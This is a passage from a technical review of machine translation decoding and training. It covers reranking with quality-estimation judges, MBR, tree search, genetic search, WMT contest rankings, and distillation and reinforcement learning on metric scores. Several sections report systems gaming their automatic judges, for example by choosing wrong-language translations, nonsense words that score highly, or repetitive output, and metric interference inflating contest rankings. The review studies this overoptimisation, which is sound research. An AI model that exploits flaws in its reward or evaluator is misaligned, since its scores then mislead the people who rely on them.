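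The Chinese text is a fairly accurate translation of the source, but into the wrong language. The judge receives only the source and the candidate, so its input doesn't specify the target language. This closely matches the rare flaw in the table above, because the decoder needed a very large pool to find a candidate that exploited it. Wrong-language output won in the earlier wide-beam experiments because the translation model gave it a high probability, but here it won even though the model rarely produced it.

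### Stopping before the pool is full

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that some sentences need more search than others with reranking, as with MBR. With both methods, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates. For reranking, they selected candidates with CometKiwi-22 and measured the result with COMET-22, so the gain was not just an increase in the score used for selection.

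That figure depends on how they define the point at which a sentence has had enough search. If Q(n) is the expected quality with n candidates, it is the smallest n for which

$$Q(n) \ge Q(1) + 0.95\,\big[Q(1024) - Q(1)\big]$$

If a sentence ends up worse with 1,024 candidates than with one, the bracket is negative and the condition already holds at n = 1. The 60% can therefore include sentences that search made worse as well as sentences that needed little search.

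Some inputs need more search than others, and Chen and colleagues used this to save time. Their method, QUIT, generates candidates in batches of eight and stops when the best reranking score has varied by no more than 0.001 over a chosen number of batches. With QE reranking, the best score can't fall, because later candidates don't change the scores of earlier ones. QUIT stops after 57 candidates on average when the check covers four batches, and after 129 when it covers eight.

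They tested three language models on the WMT 2024 test set with CometKiwi-22 as the judge and a limit of 512 candidates. Hy-MT2 and TranslateGemma are specialised for translation, while Qwen3 is a general-purpose model. One of their evaluation measures was GEMBA, in which a large language model marks the errors in a translation. It works quite differently from the judge, so it is less likely to share the judge's mistakes. Its scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. The early stops in this table use four batches:

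| Model | Search | Judge's score | ChrF++ | XCOMET | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | All 512 | 0.837 | 47.67 | 0.880 | −2.37 |
| Hy-MT2 | Early stop | 0.829 | 48.77 | 0.881 | −2.03 |
| TranslateGemma | All 512 | 0.838 | 43.59 | 0.857 | −3.12 |
| TranslateGemma | Early stop | 0.830 | 44.57 | 0.853 | −2.98 |
| Qwen3 | All 512 | 0.822 | 39.61 | 0.759 | −7.91 |
| Qwen3 | Early stop | 0.807 | 40.72 | 0.746 | −8.10 |

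Stopping early can only lower the judge's score, since the full pool contains every candidate in the smaller one, but for Hy-MT2 it improved both GEMBA and ChrF++. Hy-MT2's GEMBA score fell steadily as the pool grew, from −1.98 with the earliest stopping rule to −2.06 with eight batches, −2.16 with sixteen and −2.37 with the full pool. For Qwen3, stopping early lowered GEMBA and XCOMET and improved only ChrF++.

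The Hy-MT2 results resemble the beam search curse, although Chen and colleagues treat their results as a matter of speed and don't make the comparison. In both cases, a decoder that did worse on its own objective produced better translations by outside measures. But the harm from searching longer is much smaller here and less consistent. On the WMT 2025 test set, stopping early again improved Hy-MT2's GEMBA score, from −4.88 to −4.65, but it slightly lowered XCOMET, and both other models got worse on GEMBA. No human raters checked any of this output.

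The quality of the translation model may explain part of the difference. If the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where σ_q is the spread of quality within the pool and σ_e the spread of the judge's errors. The expected gain in quality is proportional to ρσ_q. When the two spreads are equal, that product is 0.71σ_e. If a better translation model narrows the spread of quality to 30% of that size, the product falls to about 0.09σ_e, a loss of nearly nine tenths. Even a rare flaw in the judge could then outweigh the little that remains to be gained. This would also fit the human ratings from Tan and colleagues, in which reranking did least for the largest models.

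MBR showed no such decline on the same Hy-MT2 samples. With COMET-22 as the utility function, its GEMBA score was −1.79 with all 512 candidates and −1.78 with the four-batch stop. This may be because a candidate that one metric overrates must still resemble the other samples for MBR to select it. But the two methods also used different metrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this requirement.

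It is also unclear whether a decoder can tell from the judge's scores alone when to stop. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that, for reranking, a recent rise in the best score was among the better predictors of what doubling the pool would add. The same signal worked less well when they used it to choose which sentences should go from 8 candidates to 256. As the Icelandic example shows, a score can also keep rising while quality falls, and a rule based only on the score would then keep enlarging the pool.

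### Building high-scoring translations

Best-of-N waits for high-scoring translations to turn up. A decoder can also use scores to guide what it writes. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, did this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs that look several moves ahead. It needs a value network, which predicts from an unfinished translation what score the finished text will get. Before adding each token, the decoder repeats the first three of these steps a fixed number of times:

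1. Starting from the current text, follow the most promising next tokens until reaching a text that the search has not examined yet.
2. Run the network on that text to get its next-token probabilities and predicted final score.
3. Use the predicted score to update the value of every token on the path.
4. When the budget runs out, add the token with the best record and start again from the longer text.

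In the first step, the most promising token a after text s is the one that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b v(s,b)}}{1 + v(s,a)}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the token's value so far, π(a | s) is its probability under the translation model, and v(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours probable tokens that the search has seldom tried, so the translation model still guides the search.

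Leblond and colleagues adapted BERTScore to judge translations without a reference, by comparing the words of a translation directly with those of the source. On English–French, with a budget of 50 network calls per token, tree search scored 86.31 on this measure, compared with 86.12 for best-of-N and 84.48 for beam search. With four times the budget, best-of-N overtook tree search, by 86.76 to 86.62.

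The human translations scored 82.83, below even greedy output at 84.22, so the judge was already unreliable for comparing good translations. Leblond and colleagues observed that it encouraged word-for-word translation, which helped at first by keeping the output close to the source but made the text less natural when the search budget was large enough. Some optimisation towards this flawed score still helped. In one configuration, tree search raised BLEU on English–French to 40.31, more than a point above beam search, although BLEU was not its objective.

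They also tried to maximise BLEU directly. A decoder has no reference translation to compute BLEU from, so the value network had to predict it. Tree search then did slightly worse than beam search on English–German, scoring 27.47 BLEU against 27.75. When they gave a value network the reference, which no real system would have, the same kind of search reached 38.52. The search could therefore gain more than ten BLEU points, but without the reference it lacked an accurate objective.

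Leblond and colleagues trained one network to output both next-token probabilities and a predicted score, rather than using a separate value network as the judge. The translation network therefore estimated the objective, while the program around it ran the search.

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, went further and let the decoder use a genetic algorithm to build texts that the translation model might never produce. For each Czech sentence, they took 20 English translations from beam search and 20 random samples, and copied them to make a population of 2,000. In each of 300 rounds, the algorithm repeatedly compared three candidates and kept the one with the best metric score as a parent. It then occasionally swapped the endings of two parents and replaced, added or deleted random words. The new words came from the original candidates, a bilingual dictionary or a general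 English word list.

Over 300 rounds this amounts to some 600,000 scored texts per sentence. The earlier limits on selection pressure no longer apply, because the new texts aren't samples from the translation model. Jon and Bojar tested the method on 150 sentences with a 2020 QE version of COMET as the objective, and with a sum of that metric, reference-based COMET and BLEU. For the last two, the original candidates stood in for references, as in MBR. The evaluation measures in this table include UniTE, a trained metric from a different team that played no part in the selection:

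| Objective and method | QE score | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own top choice | 0.24 | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.30 |
| QE, reranking | 0.38 | 29.5 | 0.714 | 0.33 |
| QE, evolution with dictionary words | 0.56 | 13.2 | 0.602 | 0.03 |
| QE, evolution with the word list | 0.55 | 16.7 | 0.535 | −0.33 |
| Combined metrics, reranking | 0.36 | 31.2 | 0.726 | 0.37 |
| Combined metrics, evolution | 0.42 | 29.5 | 0.717 | 0.39 |

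Choosing among 40 candidates by QE score alone slightly improved scores on both trained metrics not used for selection. Evolving the candidates raised the QE score much further but ruined the translations. One correct output, "Model was killed by chef", became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". Jon and Bojar observed that the metric gave higher scores to rare words, extra adjectives and invented names. A competent translation model would seldom produce these errors in its samples, so ordinary reranking has few chances to select them.

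Combining the metrics prevented the collapse. Jon and Bojar conclude, mainly from the rise in UniTE, that evolution with a combined objective can improve translation. Compared with reranking by the same combination, however, BLEURT fell slightly, and UniTE rose for 43% of sentences and fell for 35%. The evidence that evolution beats reranking is therefore weak, and there were no human ratings to settle the question.

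In a separate test, Jon and Bojar searched for faults in the metrics by giving the algorithm the whole word list and real reference translations. When the algorithm optimised the QE score, it raised that score for 148 of the 150 sentences and lowered UniTE for 142 of those. When it optimised reference-based COMET, it raised the score for 128 sentences but lowered UniTE for only 57. They note that the two versions of COMET had agreed with human ratings about equally well on ordinary translations. That agreement did not predict how differently the two would behave under a strong search.

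When the algorithm evolved translations for QE alone, 99% of the final outputs were texts that the translation model had not generated. The model supplied the starting population but played no part in the 300 rounds of selection that followed. The metric and a short program that kept the highest-scoring texts did the optimising.

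## How metric-optimised systems fared with human judges

Most of the experiments so far maximised one automatic metric and checked the results with another, and few had human ratings. WMT's yearly translation contest provides far more human evidence. Dozens of teams translate the same new texts, and in 2024 and 2025 the organisers ranked the results both with automatic metrics and with professional annotators. In both years, the annotators did not rank first the system that had come first on the metrics.

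### How the two rankings work

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 large language models and online services. The automatic ranking came out before the human evaluation. For most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each stretch of text that contains an error, grading the error as minor or major, and scoring the translation from 0 to 100. Systems whose scores are too close to separate form a cluster, so several can share first place.

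A metric's score for one translation can be written as

$$s = q + b + e$$

where q is the translation's real quality, b is the metric's bias towards everything that a particular system writes, and e is an error that varies from one translation to the next. Over a large test set, e normally averages out and b does not. But reranking and MBR favour candidates with a large positive e, so these errors become a steady advantage for the system, and a larger test set won't remove it.

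In a hypothetical example, system B is 2 points better than system A, and the metric measures both correctly. A's developers then add a decoder that maximises the metric, which raises A's real quality by 1 point but its score by 3. A now leads by 1 point on the metric, but annotators rate B 1 point higher. Researchers call this distortion metric interference. It occurs when the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to produce the translations and to evaluate them.

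### Two systems that led the automatic rankings

At WMT24, Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking and in eight with human annotators. Its decoder used MBR with COMET, which the organisers also used for the automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the shared metric as the likely reason for the difference.

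Tower's eight wins were still the most of any participant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model that the organisers had added, won nine. The human reference translations reached the winning cluster in seven pairs. So Tower's COMET scores exaggerated its lead over the other systems, but its translations were very good. The ranking can't show how much of that quality came from MBR and how much from the network and its training.

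The following year, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned participants that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR, and that a human ranking would replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT, from Tencent's Hunyuan family of models, led the automatic ranking in every language pair except one, but human annotators placed it considerably below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, did best in the human evaluation and won in 14 pairs.

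Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the top system in the "constrained" category, whose entrants released their networks' parameters, and it reached that category's winning cluster in 10 language pairs.

The 2025 result is weaker evidence about decoding than the 2024 one. For Tower, the organisers could point to a particular step in the decoder. In their summary of the 2025 findings, they cite Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall as evidence that automatic scores are biased, but don't attribute it to a particular method. Training a network on a metric's scores can also inflate its results on that metric, even if the decoder never uses it.

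### Human judges for every system in 2026

The organisers had also used automatic scores to drop weak entries before the human evaluation, so a good system that scored too low on the metrics could have been removed before annotators saw it. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. To make this affordable, the evaluation would sample weaker systems less and less as results came in. The annotators used a version of ESA, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), that has them evaluate several translations at once.

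The organisers released the annotations, which mark 561,481 errors from 48 systems. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to calculate scores for 44 systems in 16 of the 23 language pairs. Human translations written from scratch came first. The six strongest participating systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, UvA-MT, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen.

These ranks are unofficial, and some depend heavily on how the scores are averaged. Each spoken document counted as one item, while a software document could contribute up to 37. Weighting documents equally, rather than items, moved human-corrected machine translations from eighth to second and Kanojia and colleagues' own entry from 13th to 20th.

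An automatic judge can also misrank translations that nobody optimised for it. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, scored the 2026 systems with their own judge. It gave human-corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations that humans wrote from scratch 13.3. They wrote that only human judgments could show how to interpret this. The annotators then ranked the translations written from scratch first, although the two rankings cover different sets of language pairs. The human translators had not optimised their work for a rival metric, so FACET's low ranking probably reflects a bias in the judge. Disagreement between automatic and human rankings therefore does not by itself show that a system exploited a metric.

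### What happened when metrics chose between models

PseudoRef, the entry by Kanojia and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about selection because they recorded every candidate and its scores. They built it to produce substitutes for human reference translations, which many language pairs lacked in 2026. Seven families of models translated each document, mostly with several prompts. A program then chose one translation using QE metrics, chiefly MetricX, which is trained to predict an error score from 0 (best) to 25.

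Without a safeguard, the program chose a translation in the wrong language for 162 of the 3,277 documents. One was a film dialogue to be translated from English into Kazakh. A fluent Russian version had a MetricX score of 1.65, while the best Kazakh version had 2.58 (lower is better). Standardisation reversed the scale and turned these scores into 0.82 and 0.71, so the program would have chosen the Russian version. The researchers subtracted a penalty of up to 3 points for a wrong language, which lowered the Russian score to −2.18. With a penalty of that strength, the program chose no wrong-language translations.

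Combining metrics, as Kovacs and colleagues did, would not have helped here, because the Russian text also scored best on CometKiwi and XCOMET, the other two metrics in use.

The penalty left a less visible problem. This table compares each family's average MetricX score across all its candidates with the human ratings of the translations that the program selected:

| Model family | MetricX error score | Human rating when selected |
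|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score, but the annotators rated it far below GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Across the seven families, the MetricX and human rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

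The human ratings in the table come from different documents for each family, so some of the differences may reflect how difficult the texts were. Kanojia and colleagues therefore compared PseudoRef with the six strongest participants on the same passages. Where the program had chosen GPT-5.5 or Gemini, PseudoRef scored 81.4, which was 1.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry and 0.9 above GPT-5.5's. Where it had chosen one of the other five families, PseudoRef scored 65.2, which was 14.4 to 17.3 points below the six participants. The second group of texts was no harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both.

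They roughly estimate that a program that always kept a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation would have raised the overall rating from 75.9 to 81.3. Using the metrics to choose between strong and weak models therefore lowered the rating, and when this selected a strong model, the result was not clearly better than Gemini alone.

This seems to contradict the human ratings from Tan and colleagues, in which reranking by CometKiwi improved translations, but they selected among samples from a single model. If a metric overrates everything that one model produces, the bias b is the same for all its samples and doesn't affect which one is selected. When candidates come from several models, b can differ between them and determine which one is selected.

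TranslateGemma's high scores may come partly from its training, because the second stage rewarded translations that automatic scorers rated highly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the annotators also had information that the metrics lacked. For spoken texts, the annotators judged translations against the original video, while the QE metrics used only text, and the supplied transcripts contained recognition errors. On these texts, PseudoRef scored 25.5 points below Gemini when it used one of the five weaker families. Excluding spoken texts still leaves an overall gap of about 12 or 13 points, so the videos can't explain all of it.

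Instructions may explain some of the rest. In 2026, each text came with instructions on, for example, formality or terminology, and failing to follow them counted as an error. Kanojia and colleagues passed these instructions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but gave TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 only a plain request to translate. A judge given only the source and the translation can't penalise a translation for ignoring an instruction, so it may have overrated the output of those two models even if it judged the wording correctly.

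The metrics also poorly predicted which of the selected translations people preferred. On documents without video or images, the correlation with human ratings was 0.07 for MetricX and 0.19 for CometKiwi. Selection reduces such correlations because it removes most of the translations with bad scores. But the metrics had performed poorly on good translations before. In a separate check on the best-rated WMT25 translations with at least one marked error, only 19.8% of the passages that XCOMET flagged overlapped with an error that people had marked.

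### Pairwise judging in UvA-MT

Before the contest, Wu and colleagues used human ratings from WMT25 to compare UvA-MT's method of judging translations two at a time with QE metrics. For each language pair, they took about 200 source texts, drew eight translations of each at random from different systems, and ranked them with each method.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order as the human ratings minus the share in the opposite order. For English–Russian, the best QE metric reached 0.086, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the chosen judge, reached 0.306. If there were no ties, the metric ordered 54% of pairs correctly and Gemini 65%. For English–Chinese, the values were 0.052 and 0.224.

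Even Gemini, the better judge, picked the translation that people had rated highest in only 36.0% of the Russian cases and 20.2% of the Chinese ones. A random choice among the eight would succeed about 12.5% of the time. The metrics may do better on samples from a single model. The eight translations came from different systems, so each comparison included the metric's biases towards those systems, as in PseudoRef.

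Their evidence for generating candidates one after another is less independent. They cite a test in which CometKiwi selected among the candidates, and COMET and MetricX measured the improvement. COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so metric interference could account for part of the gain on COMET, though it is a less likely explanation for the gain on MetricX.

In the 2026 human evaluation, comparisons on passages shared with PseudoRef put UvA-MT roughly level with GPT-5.5 and about two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. UvA-MT's candidate translations came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it did well against newer or larger models. This fits the claim that using a good judge to select translations helps. But the ranking doesn't compare UvA-MT with a single translation from either of its own generators, so the size of the gain from selection is unknown.

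Competition results share this limitation, because entrants differ in their networks, training data, prompts and budgets as well as their decoders. To measure what a decoder contributes, annotators would have to rate the same network's output with and without that decoder. Results are also harder to compare between years, because the organisers deliberately chose harder texts in 2025 and changed the instructions and the annotation method in 2026.

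### Optimising for a judge without reranking

A system can avoid reranking and still depend on an automatic judge. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the company Cohere that they entered in the 2026 contest, deliberately using no MBR or similar method at decoding time. They disclose that Kocmi also organises the contest. During development, they relied heavily on GEMBA-ESA, a version of GEMBA that scores translations much as an ESA annotator would. For many of the synthetic training translations, they required a score above 70, and they used the same kind of score to measure progress. A later training stage also took its rewards from a language-model judge.

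Their comparison with other systems shows how much the choice of metric matters. Higher is better in both columns:

| System | GEMBA on WMT26 texts | XCOMET on WMT24++ texts |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

Cohere built its translator by further training Command A+, a general-purpose model. The translator scored 7.1 points higher than Command A+ on GEMBA but 0.4 points lower on XCOMET. Google Translate is 15.4 points behind on GEMBA and slightly ahead on XCOMET.

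Metric interference would produce this pattern, since GEMBA influenced the training and XCOMET belongs to another family of metrics. But the columns also use different test sets, and the 2026 texts came with instructions that an ordinary translation service may not accept. XCOMET may also miss real improvements, because it was poor at locating errors in good translations. Human ratings of the translator and Command A+ on the same texts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the GEMBA score is inflated, the cause is the network's training, because the system did not use a metric to choose among its translations in the contest.

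## Training the network on the results of search

A decoder that searches has to repeat the search for every sentence. Developers can instead run the search in advance on a large collection of sentences and train a network to produce the results directly. This is called amortised search, because one round of computation serves all later translations. At run time, the trained network needs only a decoder that uses little compute. A metric used to choose the training examples can still shape the network's translations, even though no program computes that metric any more.

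### Copying beam search

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted translators small enough to run on a phone. They started from a recurrent network with 221 million parameters, the teacher, and trained a student with 84 million in three steps:

1. Train the teacher on human translations, in this case four million English–German pairs.
2. Translate the training sentences again, using the teacher and a beam of 5.
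3. Train the student on the teacher's translations instead of the human ones, with the ordinary next-token penalty.

| Network | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam of 5 | Average probability of the greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 1.3% |
| Student trained on human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% |
| Student trained on beam search output | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% |
| Teacher trained further on selected beam candidates | 19.6 | 19.8 | 8.2% |

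Beam search added 2.9 BLEU points for the student trained on human translations but only 0.1 for the student trained on beam search output. With greedy decoding, the latter came within 0.6 points of the teacher using beam search and ran about ten times as fast. The transfer was less complete on a small Thai–English dataset, where the student trained on beam search output still gained 0.6 points from beam search.

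The last row shows that the method can improve a large network as well as compress it into a small one. For each of about half of the training sentences, Kim and Rush took the teacher's 35 best beam candidates, picked the one closest to the human translation by BLEU, and trained the teacher on those picks. Its greedy output then scored as well as its beam search output had before.

The probabilities in the table explain why greedy decoding became good enough. The student trained on beam search output concentrates its probability on far fewer translations, so the most probable next token more often leads to the most probable translation. The student also became worse at predicting human translations. Its perplexity on them, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

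Kim and Rush described the beam search output as an approximation to the teacher's mode. It is probably fortunate that the approximation was poor, because exact search later showed that the mode in other networks was an empty translation for many sentences. A student trained on true modes might have learned to produce these empty translations. Kim and Rush's student instead learned from the output of a beam of 5, which included the effects of the search errors that made beam search work.

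According to *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022), this kind of training became a default for non-autoregressive translation models, which produce all the words of a translation at once instead of from left to right. These models have trouble when a source sentence has many translations in the training data, and a teacher's output varies less than human translations do.

### Copying MBR and reranking

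Beam search is cheap enough that many systems can simply run it. MBR with a neural metric is much more expensive, so there is more to gain from moving its results into the weights. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, proceeded as follows:

1. Collect source sentences. No human translations are needed.
2. Sample 256 translations of each sentence from a teacher, which can be the network that is about to be trained.
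3. Select one translation per sentence, either by MBR with BLEURT or by reranking with a QE version of MetricX.
4. Continue training the network on the selected translations.
5. Translate new text with beam search or greedy decoding.

For 200,000 English sentences, the MBR scoring alone occupied 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for 5.1 hours. Once the network had been trained on the results, each new translation took no more computation than an ordinary beam search of width 4.

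The table gives results for an English–German network of 375 million parameters that learned from its own selected output:

| Network and decoder | BLEURT | MetricX | COMET-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, beam search | 76.78 | 80.52 | 57.79 | 85.84 |
| Original, MBR with BLEURT | 81.09 | 82.29 | 59.35 | 86.38 |
| Trained on MBR output, beam search | 77.79 | 81.42 | 59.94 | 86.25 |
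| Original, QE reranking with MetricX | 78.01 | 82.92 | 59.21 | 86.56 |
| Trained on QE output, beam search | 77.57 | 81.43 | 60.49 | 86.10 |

Finkelstein and colleagues relied mainly on COMET-20 because neither selection method had used it. On that metric, both trained networks with beam search scored higher than the original network with the more computationally intensive search. They scored slightly lower on COMET-22, which also had not been used for selection. Training therefore seems to have recovered much of the gain from search, though the exact share depends on the metric.

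The network trained on MBR output kept the smallest share of MBR's gain on BLEURT, the metric used to select the translations. MBR raised BLEURT by 4.31 points, and the trained network kept only 1.01. Part of MBR's gain probably came from candidates that BLEURT happened to overrate. A network can learn real improvements in wording because they recur across sentences, but errors that vary from sentence to sentence give it no pattern to learn.

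Professional translators also rated some of the systems, though not the two trained networks in the table. They gave an error score of 1.42 to the original network with beam search and 1.29 to QE reranking. A network trained first on about 30,000 human translations and then on its own QE-selected output scored 1.10 with beam search. Most of the improvement over the original network came from the human translations, since training on them alone lowered the score to 1.18.

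The small network improved more when the selected translations came from a stronger teacher, the large language model PaLM 2. It reached 63.51 on COMET-20 with beam search, close to the 63.76 that PaLM 2 reached with MBR. In an experiment on the smaller dataset, a second round of QE selection and training lowered COMET-20 from 59.63 to 58.06, and even lowered the MetricX score.

### Learning from rankings

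Training only on the best candidate discards the information the search produced about the others. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept some of that information in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled between 8 and 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ, a 7.1-billion-parameter language model, and ranked them by MBR with BLEURT. In most of their experiments, they formed two pairs per sentence, the best candidate with the middle one and the middle one with the worst.

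Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a network on such pairs. Let $y_w$ be the higher-ranked translation, $y_l$ the lower-ranked one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original network and $p_\theta$ the network in training. The method computes a margin

$$M = \beta \left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

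and a penalty of −log σ(M), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was in the original network.

The constant β controls how far the network moves. For the penalty to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to about 0.11, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of 23 when β is 0.7, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1.

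With β at 0.7, a version of BLOOMZ already trained for translation improved from 60.3 to 63.9 on BLEURT and from 77.0 to 78.7 on COMET for Chinese–English, using beam search before and after. MBR on the untrained network, with 32 samples per sentence, had scored 63.4 and 78.3. In a separate series of runs, Yang and colleagues varied β:

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
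| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

At low values of β, BLEURT stayed high while COMET and BLEU collapsed, and the researchers noticed that the translations had become repetitive. This is overfitting to a metric, even though the decoder does not use one. Human raters did not assess the output, but repetition is easy to recognise.

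### Reinforcement learning on quality metrics

In the methods described so far, the developers fix the training examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the network keeps generating new translations as it changes, and training raises the probability of those that score better than expected. The scorer can be any metric. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), for example, describes using word-matching metrics such as BLEU, trained metrics such as COMET, or the sum of both as the reward.

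Google's TranslateGemma combines selection in advance with reinforcement learning. Much of its first-stage training text was already a product of search. As *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each chosen source text, and a QE version of MetricX picked the best. The reinforcement learning stage then added up several rewards:

- MetricX again, as 5 minus its error score.
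- AutoMQM, a language model trained to mark translation errors.
- ChrF, measured against the synthetic translations.
- A copy of the starting network, prompted to mark phrases that a native speaker would not write.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as following instructions.

MetricX gives one score for a whole translation, and the training algorithm applies that score equally to every token. The two scorers that mark errors let the algorithm penalise the tokens at fault.

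The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had an average MetricX error score of 3.09 over 55 language pairs, down from 4.04 for Gemma 3, the model it was built from. Its score on COMET-22, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in seven of ten language pairs. The two pairs with German as the target were level, and Japanese–English got worse.

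Training used MetricX to select data and as a reward, so a better MetricX score is weak evidence of better translation. For English–German, the MetricX error score fell by 27%, from 1.63 to 1.19, while the human error score rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The two evaluations used different texts, but the human ratings don't show an improvement that large. The published comparisons also don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the first stage.

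Tencent's Hy-MT2 uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each translation's reward with those of other translations in the same group. *Hy-MT2* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) sets out the reward in detail. A simple program first gives 0 to any output with severe repetition or mixed languages. A language model then marks errors in the rest, starting from 100 points and deducting 10 to 20 for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. Output in the wrong language gets 0. The last component is a length penalty,

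$$P = \min\left(0.5 \times \frac{|L_{\text{ref}} - L|}{L_{\text{ref}}},\; 0.5\right)$$

where L is the translation's length and L_ref the length of the reference translation. The final reward is the judge's score divided by 100, minus P, and never below 0.

These safeguards address known decoding failures, such as output that is too short or in the wrong language. They also introduce a preference for translations close to the reference in length. A flawless translation that is 40% longer than the reference receives 0.80, while a translation of exactly the right length with one 15-point error receives 0.85.

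Tencent trained a specialist network in this way for each language family, then trained a single network to match the probabilities of the relevant specialist. The judge therefore influenced the released model through the specialists' weights.

On the WMT 2025 test set, the 7-billion-parameter Hy-MT2 scored 82.2 on GEMBA, up from 75.9 for its predecessor, and 63.9 on XCOMET, up from 61.6. The smallest model gained 6.8 points on GEMBA and lost 2.8 on XCOMET. The larger gains were on GEMBA, which, like the training reward, uses a language model as judge. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the predecessor was also trained with it. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes that training, which used GRPO with a language model that scored translations for qualities such as accuracy and cultural appropriateness.

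### What has moved into the weights

A simplified version of reinforcement learning shows how a metric can end up inside a network's probabilities. Suppose training maximises the average reward r, minus β times the KL divergence from the original network. The best possible network then has the probabilities

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. If two translations were equally probable at first and the metric scores one of them 0.1 higher, a β of 0.05 makes that one e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The same factor applies whether the 0.1 reflects better quality or a bias in the metric.

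The decoder's code need not change. Beam search still looks for a high-probability translation, but the probabilities now reflect comparisons made during training as well as estimates of what a human translator would write. In ordinary MBR or reranking, a program compares complete translations of the sentence being translated. After amortisation, greedy decoding compares only next tokens, and the comparisons of complete translations made during training affect its choices through the probabilities the network gives those tokens.

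A network trained on the results of search performs amortised search rather than explicit search. Under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, the network isn't an optimiser just because its output consistently scores highly. The two methods also fail differently, because an explicit search examines new candidates for every sentence, however unusual, while a trained network depends on the new sentence resembling those for which the search was run.

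### Does the metric's bias survive training?

The repetitive output from BLOOMZ shows that training can leave a network with a fault that the metric, here BLEURT, did not penalise. The fault may not have come from the MBR rankings, because DPO with a low β might produce repetition by itself.

Finkelstein and colleagues found that MBR with BLEURT improved their network's COMET-20 score before they trained it on a smaller set of MBR outputs, but lowered the score afterwards, from 58.02 to 55.21. Reranking the trained network's outputs with MetricX instead raised the score to 60.03. They concluded that using one method both to create the training data and to decode overfits to the method's metric. Perhaps training had already given the network most of the improvement available from BLEURT, so the second search selected mainly for BLEURT's errors. The drop came from that second search, since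 with beam search alone the network scored slightly higher on COMET-20 after training than before.

The network trained on MBR output and the one trained on QE output also produced translations that were more like each other's than like those of the searches they had learned from. Some resemblance is expected because both began as the same network, but the result suggests that they learned only part of what is specific to each metric.

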